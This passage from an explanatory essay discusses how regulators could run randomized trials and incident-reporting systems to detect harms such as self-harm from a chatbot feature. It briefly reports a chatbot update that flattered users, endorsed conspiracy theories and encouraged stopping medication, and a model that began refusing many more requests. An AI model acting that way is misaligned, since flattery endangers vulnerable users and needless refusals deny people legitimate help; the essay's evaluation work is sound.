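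Many people use false names online, so some accounts would match no one. If the office could match only 60% of accounts, each group would need 7.2 million users for a year instead of 4.3 million. It would be worse if the feature prompted people to enter their real names, because the office would then find more cases in the group that had the feature. The company should therefore supply only details that users gave before they were randomly assigned to a group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends testing the matching on pilot data, because matching errors can invalidate the analysis.

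The same guidelines call for informed consent by active choice, with no pre-ticked boxes, and separate consent for different uses of the data. This prevents one of the most sensitive facts about a person from being linked to their chatbot account without their knowledge. But if one user in ten agreed, the study would have a million people in each group and would take more than four years. People in distress, the group the regulator worries about, might also be less willing to agree.

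A regulator could ask an ethics committee to allow the matching without individual consent, because only totals leave the statistics office. Committees might reasonably disagree, and the law differs between countries. Randomizing regions avoids the problem, because researchers can use the hospitals' ordinary regional totals without matching anyone's account. A country with strict privacy rules might therefore accept the larger sample this requires.

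### Making people wait

Withholding the feature from half of the lonely users can be justified even though it might help them, because nobody yet knows whether it helps or harms, and a company often can't supply everyone at once anyway. One of the 16 researchers who described their experience of running trials of AI in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called phased releases a missed opportunity. Companies already release many products in stages, so choosing at random who goes first would take little extra effort. If the second group waits until the study ends, it remains a clean comparison group throughout, which avoids the errors that can arise in staggered rollouts. Its members then get the feature too, as the 2026 guidelines recommend.

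The waiting group can also be much smaller than half of users. If the company gave the feature to 18 million users and held it back from a random 2 million for a year, the study would have about a 76% chance of detecting a 20% rise, assuming everyone offered the feature used it. If only half of them used it, the chance would fall to about 27%, so the company would again do better to randomize people as they try to switch the feature on.

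Others may object that the study gives people a feature that could injure them. If the feature raises the rate by 20%, a year-long trial with 4.3 million people in each group would cause about 86 additional hospital treatments. An immediate release to all 20 million users would cause about 400 in the same year. That comparison justifies the trial only if the company would otherwise release the feature. If the regulator can forbid the release, or if earlier evidence already suggests serious danger, the regulator has to justify those 86 cases on other grounds.

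Wilder and Zhou argue that because field experiments affect the people in them, researchers have a duty to get as much scientific benefit as they can from these experiments. A trial of the feature with 50,000 users in each group would fail that standard, because it would expose people to a possible harm with almost no chance of finding out whether the feature causes it.

The guidelines also recommend stopping rules, which set out in advance what result would end a trial early. If the regulator checked the counts every three months and stopped as soon as the difference passed the 5% threshold, four checks would produce a false alarm by chance about 13% of the time. A stricter threshold at the early checks solves this and still lets the regulator stop quickly if the feature doubles the rate.

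### When the model changes before the results arrive

A chatbot can change a lot in a year. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while the researcher's team was preparing a study, a model began to refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If the company updates the model for both groups on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the effect of the feature averaged over several versions of the model. If only the group with the feature gets the update, researchers can't separate the effect of the feature from the effect of the update.

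Paskov and colleagues report proposals for developers to keep unchanged versions of their models available to researchers for the length of a study. That suits a laboratory experiment, but in a study of millions of people, freezing a model for a year would leave its known faults uncorrected. For a regulator, it seems better to let the company update the model for both groups at the same time and keep a dated record of every change. The result would then describe the feature that the company actually ran and that people were exposed to.

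*Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that works on social programmes, responds to the complaint that trials are too slow. It proposes one well-timed trial that includes a group without the product, then quick comparisons of each new version with the last. Researchers would run another full trial when the product, its users or their alternatives had changed enough.

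The quick comparisons need an outcome that appears sooner than a hospital visit. Suppose 1% of users tell the chatbot in a month that they want to hurt themselves. A test with about 43,000 users in each group could detect a 20% rise in that figure within the month. Before relying on this measure, researchers would have to show in the full trial that changes in such conversations accompanied changes in hospital treatment. Even then, an update that made the chatbot respond coldly could lead fewer users to say they want to hurt themselves without making anyone safer. IDinsight acknowledges that using substitute measures and adding up the gains from successive versions both require strong assumptions, which become less believable as more time passes after the full trial.

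Many technology companies already run comparisons of this kind, called A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to random groups of users. They often judge the versions by engagement, such as how long people stay or how often they return. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that engagement and technical data cannot show whether a product improves health or well-being. Engagement would be a particularly bad measure here, because a chatbot that messages users first will probably get more replies from both contented and desperate users.

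An A/B test already assigns users at random, which is the part of the study that outsiders find hardest to obtain. A regulator could require the company to keep a record of which users were in each group and to run the test for longer. Even with all 20 million users, a two-week test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hospital treatment only if the rise is about 75% or more.

### What existing guidance recommends

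The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, is for departments that use AI in their own work or in public services. It advises evaluators to consider an experiment first, because software makes it easy to control who gets a system and when. They can randomize who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. If none of these is possible, they can stagger the release and use a difference-in-differences comparison, or give the system only to people above some cut-off and compare those just above it with those just below.

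The guidance also lists conditions for a randomized trial. The population and outcome should be well defined, the system reasonably stable, the sample large enough, and the random assignment ethical. The chatbot feature meets most of these, though its stability is doubtful. The guidance also advises recording how things worked before the system was introduced and including enough people from any subgroup that matters. The subgroup requirement would be very hard to meet here. If teenagers were a tenth of users and had the same base rate, a study just large enough to detect a 20% rise among all users would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the same rise among teenagers.

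One of the document's invented examples shows how easily an evaluation can miss harm. In it, software flags suspicious grant applications. Officers with the software reject 2,000 of 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 1,000 of another 20,000. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. The example's stated conclusion is that the additional rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants. But if 5% of rejections are overturned, there are 100 successful appeals with the software and 50 without it, so twice as many people are known to have been wrongly rejected.

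In the other example, a government website replaces an old chatbot with one based on a language model, two months after a general overhaul of the site. Satisfaction rises and calls to the help centre fall. The evaluators combine these figures with surveys and interviews, and conclude that the new chatbot contributed to the improvement. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out a delayed effect of the overhaul. Calls might also have fallen because people gave up. Showing the new chatbot to a random half of visitors would have separated its effect from that of the overhaul, but wouldn't have shown whether people were giving up.

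J-PAL wrote its playbook for governments and donors that pay for AI in fields such as education and health. J-PAL argues that randomized trials can reveal who benefits, who is left out and what the unintended effects are, and suggests comparing AI with non-AI alternatives. It acknowledges that few such studies are complete. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises donors not to require a trial of real-world effects too early in a product's development, and IDinsight likewise recommends waiting until the product is stable.

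Waiting for a release to settle down before measuring its effects is sensible for a tutoring app that reaches a few schools at a time. But if a company releases a feature to 20 million people on one day, waiting would leave nobody without the feature to compare them with. The company can avoid this by assigning people to groups with and without the feature at the start, even if researchers begin counting outcomes later.

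The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* are the most detailed on harm. Researchers should decide in advance which harms to look for, such as lost skills, overreliance or psychological damage, and measure them the same way in both groups. They should report all of them, including those that are not statistically significant, and treat a higher dropout rate in one group as a possible sign of harm.

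The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier studies don't show what size to expect, which is far too large for a rare harm. A rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000 is an effect of about 0.002 standard deviations, so a trial planned this way would be tens of thousands of times too small to detect it.

The guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, to prevent false discoveries. With 4.3 million person-years in each group, this stricter test would cut the chance of detecting the harm from 80% to about 50%. A false alarm might lead the company to drop a useful feature, but a missed harm would put 400 more people in hospital each year. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for very large trials registered in advance, which would include this one.

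### Harms that nobody planned to count

A trial designed around self-harm will not reveal that the chatbot has persuaded some users to stop taking their epilepsy medicine. Somebody has to suspect it first, and that may be the users themselves. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose permanent systems in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. Relatives could report too, which matters when the user is too ill to do so. The organisation running the system would look for patterns across the reports and act on them.

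The plan is based on the American system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. Officials investigate a problem if people report it unexpectedly often compared with how often it would normally occur. Reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, stood out in this way after Covid vaccination.

Something similar happened informally with ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it too eager to agree with users. People posted examples online in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged them to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. OpenAI had not found the problem in its own tests. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects only people with epilepsy might never attract attention on social media, but a reporting system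 could bring together twenty accounts from people who don't know one another.

Reports of problems have to be specific enough to reveal a pattern, which a general satisfaction score would hide. A hospital that collects doctors' complaints about software for writing up appointments might learn, for example, that the software makes mistakes when patients must take a drug on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and tell the developer what to correct.

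Like incident databases, these systems can't show how common a harm is or whether the product caused it, and a single news story can produce hundreds of reports in a week. Comparing the share of reports that mention a particular harm partly helps. If 40 of every 1,000 reports about the new feature mention stopping medication, compared with 10 of every 1,000 about the rest of the chatbot, a general increase in complaints about the feature doesn't explain the difference. But the feature could attract more people who take medicine, or journalists could have written about that very problem.

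If the company has kept its randomized groups, researchers can test the suspicion without starting a new trial. The statistics office could count hospital admissions for epileptic seizures in both groups, using the same matching as for self-harm. If researchers had also checked dozens of other diagnoses, they would have to treat a difference with caution and confirm it with later admissions or in another country.

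Who runs the reporting system also matters. The company that released the model can attach the conversation to each report and correct a fault within days, but it also decides which patterns deserve attention. A regulator or charity has less reason to ignore a pattern that would embarrass the company, but may not be able to see the conversations or find out which version of the model produced them.
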